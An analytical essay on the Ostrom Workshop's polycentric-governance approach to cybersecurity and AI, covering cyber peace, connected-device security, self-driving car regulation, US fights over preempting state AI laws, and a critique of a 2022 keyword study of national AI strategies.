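# The Ostrom Workshop cybersecurity program and polycentric governance of artificial intelligence

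## What is polycentric governance, and how did the program first use it for cybersecurity?

In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision-makers take account of one another through cooperation, competition and conflict resolution. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea at Indiana University in Bloomington, where they studied how people manage shared resources and public services. Scott Shackelford, a professor of business law and ethics there, began applying it to cybersecurity in the early 2010s. He and several colleagues, among them Anjanette (Angie) Raymond, Rachel Dockery and Isak Nti Asare, have since argued that artificial intelligence is also better governed by many linked institutions than by one regulator. Shackelford and Dockery made this argument in "Governing AI", using terms that come mostly from the cybersecurity work.

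### The Workshop and its people

The Ostroms founded their research center, now the Ostrom Workshop, in 1973. Indiana University traces its work on shared resources to the 1990 book *Governing the Commons* by Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The Workshop has seven lines of research, from food systems to outer space, and two of them deal with digital technology.

One is the Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance, which Shackelford directed for years. He also became executive director of the whole Workshop on February 3, 2020, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director* (2020). The other is Raymond's Program on Data Management and Information Governance, which dates from November 2017. The Ostrom Workshop's *Data Management & Information Governance* page names her as its director and describes work such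 as helping city governments plan their use of data and turning Elinor Ostrom's principles into questions for groups that want to pool data.

It is less clear who runs the cybersecurity program now. On August 4, 2025, Shackelford became associate vice president and vice chancellor for research at Indiana University, and the Ostrom Workshop announced the move without mentioning his posts there. An undated university directory lists him as both executive director and program director. "The program" is also a loose name for the group behind the AI articles. According to *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights* (Shackelford, Asare and colleagues, 2022), Dockery was then at the law school and ran the university's cybersecurity clinic, and Asare was at the school of global and international studies.

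### What the Ostroms contributed

A fishery is the textbook common-pool resource. It is hard to keep boats out, and any fish one boat catches is no longer available to the others. Each crew gains by catching more and leaving restraint to everyone else, so the stock collapses and every crew ends up worse off. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, and for a long time the usual remedies were to split the resource into private property or put the state in charge.

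Elinor Ostrom looked at communities that had done neither. Some had kept pastures, irrigation canals and fishing grounds going for generations under rules that they made and enforced themselves. Others had failed. Comparing them, she found eight features in the communities that lasted, which she called design principles:

1. Defined boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
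2. Proportionality: what members take out is in line with what they put in, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Collective choice: the people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitoring: users, or people answerable to them, keep watch on the resource and on each other.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offense costs little and a fifth costs a lot.
6. Dispute resolution: members can settle quarrels quickly and cheaply.
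7. Minimal recognition of rights: outside governments let the group make its own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource is large, small groups run their own affairs inside bigger ones.

The last of these led to the idea of nested governance, in which rules are made at several levels (firm, city, state, nation, international body) and each level operates within the next and supports it.

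Polycentric governance is a fairly natural thing to try on computer networks, where every company may benefit if all of them clean up their infected machines, but none wants to go first. Suppose ten companies share a network, and each company's cleanup costs it 5 and saves all ten companies 1 each. A company that cleans up alone loses 4. If all ten do it, each pays 5 and saves 10.

Vincent Ostrom's contribution was a definition of the wider system in which such groups sit. Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022), in their *Introduction* to the edited volume *Cyber Peace*, quote it from his 1991 book *The Meaning of American Federalism*. It has three elements:

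- There are "many autonomous units formally independent of one another". A ministry with ten regional offices fails this test, because the ministry can overrule the offices.
- The units choose "to act in ways that take account of others". Ten agencies that ignore each other are merely fragmented.
- They do so through "cooperation, competition, conflict, and conflict resolution". So rivalry is part of the system, provided that the units have some way of settling their fights.

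This definition describes a structure, and a polycentric system can still perform badly. The political scientist Michael McGinnis, whom Shackelford often cites, puts the idea in more normative terms, saying that a group facing a collective-action problem should be free to address it however its members think best, through existing bodies or new ones. Most of the disputes over the program's work are about whether the structure alone is enough to produce the results McGinnis hopes for.

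### From the seabed to the internet

Shackelford came to the internet through his work on the global commons. International lawyers use this term for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction, which everyone may use and no one may own. They include Antarctica, the high seas, the deep seabed, outer space, and the atmosphere. For some of these, above all the seabed and outer space, states worked out shared rules under the common heritage of mankind, a vague doctrine that calls for a fair division of scarce resources. In *The Future of Frontiers* (2019), Shackelford argued that this order is weakening as regional and bilateral accords replace UN treaties that need everyone's consent. He wrote about the closing of the seas in 2011 and about space weapons and orbital debris in 2014. Between those two papers, he asked whether cyberspace was going the same way.

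Cyberspace only loosely resembles a commons such as a fishery. Cables and servers sit on national soil and mostly have private owners, and sending an email does not use up the internet the way fishing uses up cod. Shackelford wrote that people do not always use the term "global commons" accurately, and he tends to qualify cyberspace's inclusion with "some argue". But cyberspace does share the collective-action problem, and it also has many overlapping authorities with no one in charge.

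Shackelford (2013) made the argument at length in "Toward Cyberpeace". He thought that existing methods were failing, and he argued that treating cyberattacks as a kind of war oversimplifies them and draws attention away from the full range of threats that companies and countries face. He also objected to more state control, the remedy that a growing number of governments preferred. The Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy site, had already described his work as contrasting self-organization from below with the state-centered approach then gaining ground at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

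He illustrated the contrast with three organizations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in 1998, coordinates the system that matches website names with numerical addresses. The ITU was his example of the state-centered model. In a later article he wrote that the internet's early governors were mostly graduate students waiting for an authority to show up, and that none did until ICANN. The IETF developed in the meantime. It is open and fairly flat, and it adopts ideas because they work, whatever the proposer's rank. It is about as close as the internet comes to one of Elinor Ostrom's self-governing villages, and it has succeeded in getting computers to communicate, which nearly everyone on the network wants. Security is a harder test of self-governance because some of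 the people on the network are attackers.

Shackelford called on almost everyone to act, including companies, governments, international bodies, and "engaged individuals and institutions" willing to lead. They would form a network of regimes at several levels and clarify the norms (shared expectations about conduct) for companies and states. His modest goal was to reduce crime, espionage and conflict online to levels "comparable to other business and national security risks". In *Exploring the Meaning of Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2014) wrote that none of his suggestions would be enough alone, but that together they could begin to build a culture of cyber peace.

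The clearest example of how small efforts become large ones came later. In November 2018, French president Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a statement of principles such as protecting civilian infrastructure. More than 50 nations signed on the first day, along with 130 companies and 90 universities and nongovernmental groups. By early 2020, 77 nations and over 600 companies had signed. The Call is not binding, but Shackelford and colleagues argued that such agreements establish common ground that legislators could eventually write into enforceable law. A norm can also become binding without legislation, as customary international law, if states follow it consistently and accept it as law.

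### What "cyber peace" means

The goal of this work, "cyber peace", was discussed before Shackelford adopted the term. The phrase came into wider use through a program at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences in December 2008, and for some years writers mostly used it in a negative sense, to mean damage control after attacks. Shackelford wanted it to mean more than that. The Ostrom Workshop's program page calls an end to cyberattacks desirable but unlikely in the near term, and asks what a positive cyber peace might look like instead. This approach follows the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who helped found peace studies in the 1960s and saw the absence of violence as only a starting point.

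By 2022 the definition had four parts. A positive cyber peace is a polycentric system that respects human rights, spreads internet access together with good security practice, strengthens governance through multi-stakeholder collaboration, and promotes stability and sustainable development. ("Multi-stakeholder" means that governments, companies, engineers and civil society share in making the rules.)

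If cyber peace *is* a polycentric system, then the claim that polycentric governance leads to cyber peace is partly true by definition, and no evidence could count against that part. The 2013 version, with its target of ordinary business risk, is easier to test, at least in principle. In the first chapter of the 2022 volume, Renée Marlin-Bennett argues that positive cyber peace is still full of contradictions, since some advocates use the term for a condition and others for a set of practices. Shackelford and his co-editors accept that the term is hard to define.

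A more practical objection is that some of the strongest actors online benefit from insecurity, whereas the villagers in Elinor Ostrom's cases all wanted the fishery to survive. The historian Jason Healey said in 2014 that the US government liked the Wild West because "it lets us do more attack and exploitation". In the closing chapter of the same volume, Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue similarly conclude that states in general want to keep their ability to attack and, since about 2016, have competed over whose norms prevail. Vincent Ostrom's definition allows for such conflict but does not explain why it should end well.

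### Toasters

Connected devices are a good example because the incentives are easy to see. The maker of a cheap internet-enabled toaster saves money by shipping early and skipping the security work, and the buyer can't tell a secure toaster from an insecure one. If someone hijacks the toaster and uses it to attack a hospital, neither the maker nor the buyer bears the loss. *When Toasters Attack* (Shackelford, Raymond and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem at a time when Microsoft expected the number of connected devices to grow from 11 billion in 2013 to 50 billion in 2020. In a shorter piece with the same title, Shackelford asked whether security would keep pace or whether firms would rush products to market and attackers would exploit the flaws, as in the late 1990s.

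The longer article proposes combining regulation from below with regulation from above. The argument is that engineers and manufacturers know the devices and can revise a standard quickly, but they can't force a firm to follow it. A legislature can, but it moves slowly, and one detailed rule is unlikely to suit both a refrigerator and a self-driving car. Under this proposal, the law sets duties, the industry works out how to meet them, and each side corrects the other.

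*Have You Updated Your Toaster* (Shackelford and Bradner, 2021) describes some of the levels by comparing Europe with the United States. In Europe, it covers the General Data Protection Regulation, which binds firms that handle personal data, and the Network and Information Security Directive, which requires member states to impose security duties on operators of essential services. In the United States, the main instrument was the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, which is voluntary for private firms. The levels affect each other even though no level has authority over the others. For example, a manufacturer that redesigns a product to comply with European law will often sell the same product in the United States.

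This is the most persuasive use of the theory in the program's early work, I think because it depends on manufacturers responding to rules and customers, which they generally do, rather than on hostile states becoming cooperative. It also shows how much the approach depends on its top-down half, because without the binding European law, all that remains is advice that firms had little reason to take.

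### The comparison with climate change

Shackelford (2016), in *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks*, compared the two problems. Both involve billions of actors, weak enforcement and free riders, who benefit from other people's restraint. He found hope in the Paris Agreement of 2015, which 195 nations negotiated after the United States and China had made their own deal and more than five hundred American mayors had signed up to voluntary cuts. He granted that the pledges might still leave the world on course to pass two degrees of warming, but argued that it was better to start building norms than to wait for a consensus that might come too late. The analogy is weakest on how small efforts add up, the point that matters most to it, because an attacker can look for the one firm that did nothing, whereas a ton of carbon counts the same whoever cuts it.

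### The evidence

The early articles rest mainly on institutional history, legal comparison and analogy. "Toward Cyberpeace" is a set of case studies, from which Shackelford cautiously concluded that polycentric analysis "may provide new insights" into cybersecurity and internet governance. This conclusion is about how to think about these subjects, and it does not show that networks under polycentric governance suffer fewer or less costly attacks.

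The most systematic data from this period come from *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace* (Shackelford and Kastelic, 2016). It examined governance trends in thirty-four national cybersecurity strategies, the documents in which governments set out their long-term plans. By April 2020, more than seventy states had published such a strategy. Shackelford and colleagues later singled out the finding that states tend to view these issues in terms of national security. That finding is a little awkward for polycentric theory, which favors less state-centered governance. Because the study examined only the texts of the strategies, it can't show whether they reduced attacks.

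Part of the trouble is that the data are hard to get. Anne Boustead and Shackelford give three reasons in a chapter of the 2022 volume: companies and agencies have little incentive to publicize their security decisions, the work needs experts from several fields, and researchers often can't identify everyone in the population they want to study. They recommend more public-private partnerships and wider publication of data. The cybersecurity safety board that the program later proposed would supply some of the missing data by investigating serious breaches.

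## Why do the authors prefer linked institutions to a single AI regulator?

Shackelford and Dockery (2019) extended the polycentric approach from cybersecurity to artificial intelligence in *Governing AI*, which they posted online in November 2019 and list as a 2020 publication in a Cornell law journal. They write in the abstract that AI is already used in apps, cars and medical devices, and that it causes legal, social, economic and cultural problems. Governments, industries and users around the world all have a stake in it. State, national and international regulators are considering what to do, but they have "little sense" of how one regulator's work could support another's. Shackelford and Dockery conclude that AI needs new forms of nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China.

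To favor linked institutions over a single regulator, one has to believe that the offices can learn to work together without a boss and that a boss would do worse. A reader could accept all of the preceding description and still want a single regulator, because putting someone in charge is the obvious remedy when fifty offices don't know what the others are doing.

Other writers also see advantages in having many centers of authority. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists two: jurisdictions that try different rules at the same time find out sooner what works locally, and a lobbyist who wants to bend the rules has to succeed in many places. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that central regulation can be slow and can miss local knowledge, but it would still have the central regulator set minimum protections and let cities decide matters beyond them. The variety of AI is another reason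 to have several regulators, because an official who understands insulin pumps may know nothing about how self-driving cars change lanes. But one agency can have several departments, so variety alone doesn't justify having several regulators.

Claiming that AI governance *is* polycentric is different from claiming that it should be. Few people would deny that it has many centers. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that states lead AI regulation in the United States and that even in China, where authority is more centralized, local governments have done much of the experimenting. But Vincent Ostrom's definition also requires the units to be formally independent and to take account of one another, and Chinese cities are not independent of Beijing. If regulators in 2019 knew as little about each other's work as Shackelford and Dockery thought, AI governance was then fragmented, and their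 article is best read as a case for making it polycentric.

### Who makes the rules for a self-driving car?

Shackelford and Dockery pay special attention to autonomous vehicles, which are a good test because so many bodies already make rules for cars:

- **International.** The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common rules of the road for its members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite its revision to cover autonomous vehicles as an early piece of AI governance. The United States is not a member.
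- **Professional.** SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of automation. According to *Understanding AV Regulation* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted them in 2016. They were still the starting point for The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), an interview with the Harvard lecturer Mark Fagan.
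- **Federal.** NHTSA sets safety standards for how companies build vehicles.
- **State.** States regulate how people operate vehicles, and they have their own rules on who is liable for a crash.
- **City.** Boston and Portland, Oregon, have set policy on when and where companies may test.

The SAE levels are a small success for the theory. Engineers wrote a voluntary standard, and a federal agency adopted it because it was useful.

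The boundary between federal and state authority has held up less well. It made sense as long as the car and the driver were separate, but Browne (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, pointed out that a fully autonomous car replaces the driver. If the software runs a red light, it is unclear whether the manufacturer built a defective vehicle or someone operated a sound one badly, so federal and state officials can each say the matter is or isn't theirs.

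Conflicts also arise over details. UC Davis' *Why Federal AV Policy Is a Necessary -- But Not Sufficient -- Step*, an older policy brief, counted twenty-nine states with policies on autonomous vehicles. California required the vehicles to record the 30 seconds before a crash, while the federal standard called for 5. A manufacturer can satisfy both by recording 30. Conflicts over liability are harder to resolve, because no design can satisfy two states that would hold different people liable. The brief supports state and local experiments but also recommends a federal policy, which is close to nested governance.

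In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. The trade site BTW Media listed what each party could have changed beforehand. Uber controlled the software, the test speed, the staffing and the operator's training. Uber and Volvo together controlled the integration that switched off the car's factory collision-avoidance system. The operator behind the wheel could have braked. Arizona, whose governor had invited the industry to the state, set the terms of testing on its roads, and NHTSA had authority over defects.

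Afterwards, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the causes. The NTSB can't issue orders, but it publishes its findings, and *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites its lessons from each crash as one reason flying has become so safe. Such a body suits a polycentric system well because it gives all the other bodies the same facts without taking over their jobs.

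The crash itself gives the theory less support, because the safeguards in Tempe weren't independent. Uber was involved in the software, the operator's training and the disabling of Volvo's system, so one bad decision at the company could weaken several safeguards at once. Writers on polycentricity often say that overlapping authorities provide redundancy, so that one catches what another misses. Four independent safeguards that each miss one danger in ten would all miss the same danger only once in ten thousand times. But adding authorities does little good if they all rely on the same firm to be careful.

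Some critics draw the opposite lesson from cars, that there was too little central action. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that people died because Congress failed to pass two federal bills from 2017 onward, and notes that more than 278,000 people died in traffic between 2018 and 2024. The institute, a free-market think tank, grants that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. A realistic figure would be much lower. If autonomous vehicles had done 1% of the driving in those years and had halved the death rate on those trips, they would have saved about 1,400 people. Losing that many people is a serious harm of waiting for many authorities to agree. It is also a result of Congress failing to do its part, and nested governance depends on action at the national level.

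### Would one international body do better?

Cihon and colleagues asked the same question at the global level. They looked at how centralized and fragmented regimes had fared in trade, the environment and other fields, and identified six considerations.

| Consideration | Favors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules carry such weight that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures that might clash with them |
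| Cost and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental treaties, many with their own meetings and reports, strain poorer countries |
| Speed and brittleness | Many bodies | Nineteen countries cut tariffs in 8 months in 1947; a later round with 125 parties took 91 months |
| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators watered down the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
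| Forum shopping (taking an issue to whichever body suits you) | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to friendlier bodies; campaigners won a landmine ban by starting a new forum |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but over decades |

Poor coordination can do serious damage. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was therefore worsening the problem another was meant to address. No one was responsible for noticing the conflict, and governments didn't fix it until the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades later.

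Cihon and colleagues' greatest worry about centralization is locking in a badly designed central body, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a weak institution that already occupies the field can block better ones. They don't favor either structure. They expect fragmentation to persist for now and propose monitoring whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether they take steps to work together, and whether anyone tries to fill the gaps. Surveys of experts, network analysis and automated comparison of documents could provide the data.

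This proposal would also test whether AI governance is polycentric in Vincent Ostrom's sense or merely scattered. That is better than arguing from the theory, because it leaves open the possibility that the bodies are not organizing themselves and that someone should centralize governance.

The choice between one regulator and many can also vary by subject. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a federalist case for polycentric AI governance in which countries coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and interoperability, and set their own rules on everything else. This seems right but incomplete. Experiments are useful when failures stay local and others can learn from them, as with a bad city rule on delivery robots. But if a permissive country lets a company release a model that helps people attack power grids everywhere, other countries share the damage and learn the lesson too late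 to prevent it. So the case for many centers weakens as the possible harm grows and spreads, and for the worst cases Cihon and colleagues' point about political power carries more weight.

### Can rival powers be linked?

"Nested governance" is an odd term for what Shackelford and Dockery want among the United States, the European Union and China. Nested governments sit inside one another, as a city does within a state and a state within a nation, but no higher authority sits above these three powers to settle their disputes. At most, they can form the looser kind of polycentric system, in which independent equals adjust to each other.

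Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, doubt that they are doing even this. Guo and Zhang compare the networks of concepts that the three powers use when they treat AI as a security matter. They find that the powers all talk about safety, risk and accountability, but that their regulatory frameworks are "fundamentally divergent and mutually unintelligible". Guo and Zhang don't think geopolitical rivalry fully explains this. In their view, each power has a different idea of what kind of thing it is governing.

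*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's work on water and fisheries to argue that networked governance may suit AI better than a single point of control. It also argues that countries can achieve much through mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's approvals without having the same rules. But a regulator has to understand a foreign approval before accepting it, and Guo and Zhang think that understanding is missing. Mutual recognition therefore looks more promising for crash recorders than for military AI.

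Houser and Raymond (2021), in *It Is Time to Move Beyond the ‘AI Race’ Narrative*, think the rivalry between countries over AI is a mistake. Both were at the Ostrom Workshop's data program when they posted the article in 2020. They contrast AI with the moon landing, which the United States achieved mostly with local knowledge, and argue that no country can fully develop AI, fifth-generation wireless networks and connected devices at home. But US policy and the lack of cooperation between countries have left these technologies in a "competitive, war-like environment". Houser and Raymond want governments to treat them as critical infrastructure within a global system, cooperate on investment and standards, and aim to benefit humanity.

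Whether such cooperation can last depends on what a country gets by breaking away. Suppose two countries each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, and a country that cooperates alone gets 0. If the country that breaks away gets 3, neither has a reason to leave a working agreement, although neither wants to be the only one in it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the country that breaks away gets 5, each does better by leaving whatever the other does, and the agreement collapses. Houser and Raymond's claim that no country can do it alone amounts to saying that a country gets little by breaking away, whereas people who talk about winning the race think it gets a lot.

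The evidence since then is mixed. A January commentary in Fortune (2026) also called the "AI race" a misnomer, but it reported that the race framing was everywhere, including from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the United States needs export controls to win. It also reported that President Trump had decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China for a 25% fee, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the death. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) sees a distributed system of governance emerging in forums where countries work on the same problems without asking for uniform rules. None of this shows that the leading powers would hold back when doing so hurt their interests.

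The space comparison can also support Houser and Raymond's argument. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* recounts that the two superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 even as they raced to the moon. The treaty called space the "province of all mankind". But attitudes later changed, and Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council under Trump, denied that space was a global commons or a public good.

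### Is AI a commons?

AI mostly isn't a common-pool resource. A chatbot is what economists call a club good, because questions don't use up the model and the company can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. The processors that run the model are ordinary private goods. A model that anyone can download is close to a public good, because nobody can keep others from using it and copying it takes nothing from anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers treating safety as a public good for the whole world. Everyone would benefit from it, including those who did nothing to provide it.

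This weakens the case for Elinor Ostrom's design principles more than the case for polycentric governance. The principles came from groups sharing a resource that could run out, and a rule that members should take in proportion to what they put in has no clear meaning for a language model. Polycentric governance can apply to any collective-action problem, including AI safety. A company that spends six months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors and their customers get part of the benefit.

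A more important difference is that the crews in Elinor Ostrom's fishing villages were roughly equal, knew each other and expected to be there the next year, whereas in AI, as Cihon and colleagues note, a few actors control most of the computing power and expertise.

It isn't clear whether this favors a single regulator or many. A single regulator gives a large company one place to lobby. With many regulators, the company has to take part in every forum, but so does everyone else. If following one forum properly costs $200,000 a year, following ten costs $2 million, which is a small sum for a leading AI company but more than many charities have. Cihon and colleagues saw signs of this in 2019, when leading firms took part in the expert group of the OECD (the club of mostly rich countries) but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. Wu likewise finds that the new AI rules let private companies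 embed themselves in public policymaking.

The Ostroms' successors accept that polycentric systems can decay. In a 2020 paper, Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel asked when polycentric governance is sustainable, and looked for causes of dysfunction inside the system as well as in outside shocks. In forum shopping, for example, companies use the freedom the system gives them to move to laxer jurisdictions. If enough of them do, stricter jurisdictions have to relax their rules or lose the industry. More freedom to choose won't fix this, so someone has to set minimum rules, and in most countries that means the national government.

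### The fight over state AI laws

The United States is debating how far federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99–1 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A coalition of technology companies then tried to get a similar provision into the defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported in early December that this effort had apparently failed too. These companies seem to find fifty legislatures harder to deal with than one. That fits the claim that dispersed power resists capture, but it fits equally well with companies simply wanting to avoid complying with fifty sets of rules.

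President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that same month. California had the most to lose, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. S&P Global (2025) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures responded by calling for "partnership, not preemption". The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal move since then, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports its position that neither a president nor an agency can cancel these laws. That position is stronger for presidents than for agencies, because Congress can certainly override state law, and courts let an agency do so where Congress has given it the power.

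Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A June draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Also in June, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against preemption, objecting that Congress would be removing state protections without replacing them, according to Route Fifty's *Worries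 mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

The House draft resembles the old arrangement for cars, in which the federal government regulates how companies build the product and states regulate how people use it, and it would probably run into the same difficulty. If a hiring system discriminates because of the data its developer chose, a state law against that discrimination could count as regulating either use or development, and the courts would spend much of the three years deciding which.

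Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This is much closer to a single regulator. It would set the national minimum that a polycentric system needs for the worst risks, but it would also prevent states from setting stricter rules. Congress could let states exceed the federal minimum, though companies would then still face the patchwork of state laws they want to escape.

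The best argument for keeping the state laws is that states learn from each other's experiments. Testing this would require checking whether legislatures copy the laws that worked and repeal the ones that didn't. Counting the laws passed doesn't show this. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

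## What did their comparison of national AI strategies find?

*Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights*, a 2022 article by Shackelford, Asare, Dockery, Raymond and Alexandra Sergueeva, compared national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their goals and principles for developing and using AI. The team wanted to know whether ideas such as transparency and accountability were appearing in many countries' plans. Governments need some common ground to coordinate on AI without a shared regulator. If their plans shared these ideas, states might be able to agree on norms, some of which might later become customary international law. The team concluded that state practice was converging on certain principles, above all on using AI for public benefit. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that governments had started to talk about AI in similar terms.

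### How they counted

They chose seven themes from earlier analyses of AI initiatives: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centered design and public benefit. They listed keywords for each theme and used a word parser, a program that counts how often each word appears. They treated the count as "a rough proxy for the focus of the strategy". Then they pooled the counts from all the documents to see which themes had the highest totals, and read the texts for meaning and context.

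They describe the sample as more than forty strategies, but explain in a footnote that they ran only twenty-seven through the parser. When a country had several documents, they kept one and generally set aside specialized texts on subjects such as jobs or research, which they thought would skew the counts. They also left out the European Union's strategy, because it covers a region, and the United Arab Emirates, which had a minister for AI but no policy document they could find.

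The documents ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words. In a pooled count, the longest would contribute about twenty times as many matches as the shortest even if both gave a theme the same emphasis, so the totals give more weight to governments that wrote longer documents. The team acknowledged that many keywords also matched text that had little to do with their theme.

| Theme | Terms on its list | Problem the team reported |
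|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 34 | "Framework", "model" and "law" were often generic policy language |
| Fairness | 24 | Governments used "ethical" as a catch-all |
| Transparency | 20 | "Responsible AI" gave so many false matches that they removed it |
| Security | 19 | "Security" also matched "social security" and "job security" |
| Public benefit | 17 | "Public" often meant the public sector |
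| Privacy | 10 | "Private" mostly meant private companies |
| Human-centered design | 7 | Most of Japan's matches came from "human resources" |

"Model" may be the worst of these keywords, because in a document about AI it usually means a piece of software. If a government wrote that its researchers had trained a larger model, the parser would count that as a mention of accountability. Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge that such general terms often appear "without substance".

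### What came out ahead

The team concluded that governments devoted most of their documents to public benefit and accountability and only touched on the other five themes. They also found that countries gave broadly similar amounts of text to each theme, and saw this as a strong reason to work together on norms.

The keyword lists could have produced part of this ranking. Accountability had more than three times as many terms as privacy, so it had more chances to score. List length doesn't explain the whole ranking, since fairness had more terms than public benefit and still scored far lower. But the public benefit list included "public", "services", "education" and "economy", which appear in almost any government plan. The team could have checked for this by running the same lists on national strategies for railways or tourism. If public benefit and accountability came first there too,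 the ranking would reflect how governments write and have little to do with AI. The team also describes three different words as the most common keyword in three different places ("security", "human" and "public"), which can't be true of all three.

Their reading of the documents is more useful than the word counts because it shows how much policies described with the same word could differ. Almost every government wrote about security. China wanted video analysis and biometric identification to help its police, and Singapore planned to automate immigration clearance for every traveler. France and Canada warned that using AI for security could lead to mass surveillance and erode personal autonomy. A word parser would record all four as interested in security, although China and Singapore were promoting the kind of use that worried France and Canada. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence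 plans in 34 countries* describes a similar split over war, with some governments mentioning AI weapons in their plans and others condemning AI-enabled warfare.

Apart from some outliers, national strategies used privacy keywords at similar rates, but Shackelford and colleagues judged that governments probably diverged more on privacy than on any other theme. Finland planned legislation to make data available to businesses. South Korea, which has one of the strictest privacy laws, sorted data into three levels with different sharing rules for each. The outliers differed even more. Canada treated privacy as a fundamental human right and discussed stronger laws, while Russia did not mention privacy rights.

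The strategies agreed on some substantive points. The United States, Sweden, France and Germany all wrote that developers must build in security from the design stage. Many of the governments that discussed human control over AI decisions also wanted people to keep final responsibility. These commitments are specific enough to check whether a government keeps them, which is hard to do with a general promise of ethical AI.

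### From shared words to international law

The hope that strategies could lead to binding rules assumes that governments that use the same words care about the same things, that these shared concerns will lead them to act alike, and that if they all act alike, their conduct may eventually become law. The word counts bear only on the first assumption, and they measure attention at best.

The last step in the chain has an established legal test, set out in International Law Commission conclusions that the UN General Assembly reproduced in *Identification of customary international law* (2019). The test requires separate evidence that a practice is general and that states accept it as law.

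Some of the details support the team's case. State practice can consist of words as well as actions, and official publications can be evidence that a state accepts a rule as law, so national strategies are a reasonable place to look for evidence of both. A norm also doesn't have to exist for a minimum time before it becomes law, so one about AI could in principle become law within a few years.

But the practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, and the strategies were inconsistent on surveillance and privacy. A plan may also never be carried out. According to the team, the American strategy had no clear timeline, no measurable milestones and no new funding. Some of the documents weren't written by the state concerned. The New Zealand text came from the AI Forum of New Zealand, a nongovernmental group, and the team credits the Mexican white paper to the British embassy in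 Mexico. The team also attributes to New Zealand three rules for regulating AI that come from a New York Times opinion piece by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

Acceptance as law is harder to show. A state has to follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just out of habit. Public benefit, the theme on which the team saw the most convergence, meets this test especially poorly. Denmark wants to use AI in health care because it expects better health care, and nobody thinks international law requires it to. Human responsibility for AI decisions is a better candidate because it could be a rule about conduct. Governments would still have to treat it as an obligation, for example by citing it in court or protesting when another state broke it.

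This route to binding rules also fits poorly with polycentric theory. Companies, engineers and charities are central to polycentric governance, but under the UN General Assembly's test their conduct does not count as practice that forms customary law and can only help in assessing what states and international organizations do.

### The team's own doubts

Shackelford and colleagues raised several of these problems themselves and called their findings a starting point. They warned that principles can become meaningless if governments define them too broadly, and asked what fairness means in a strategy and who gets to define it. Finland's government had admitted in 2017 that no one had specified what principles such as transparency meant in practice.

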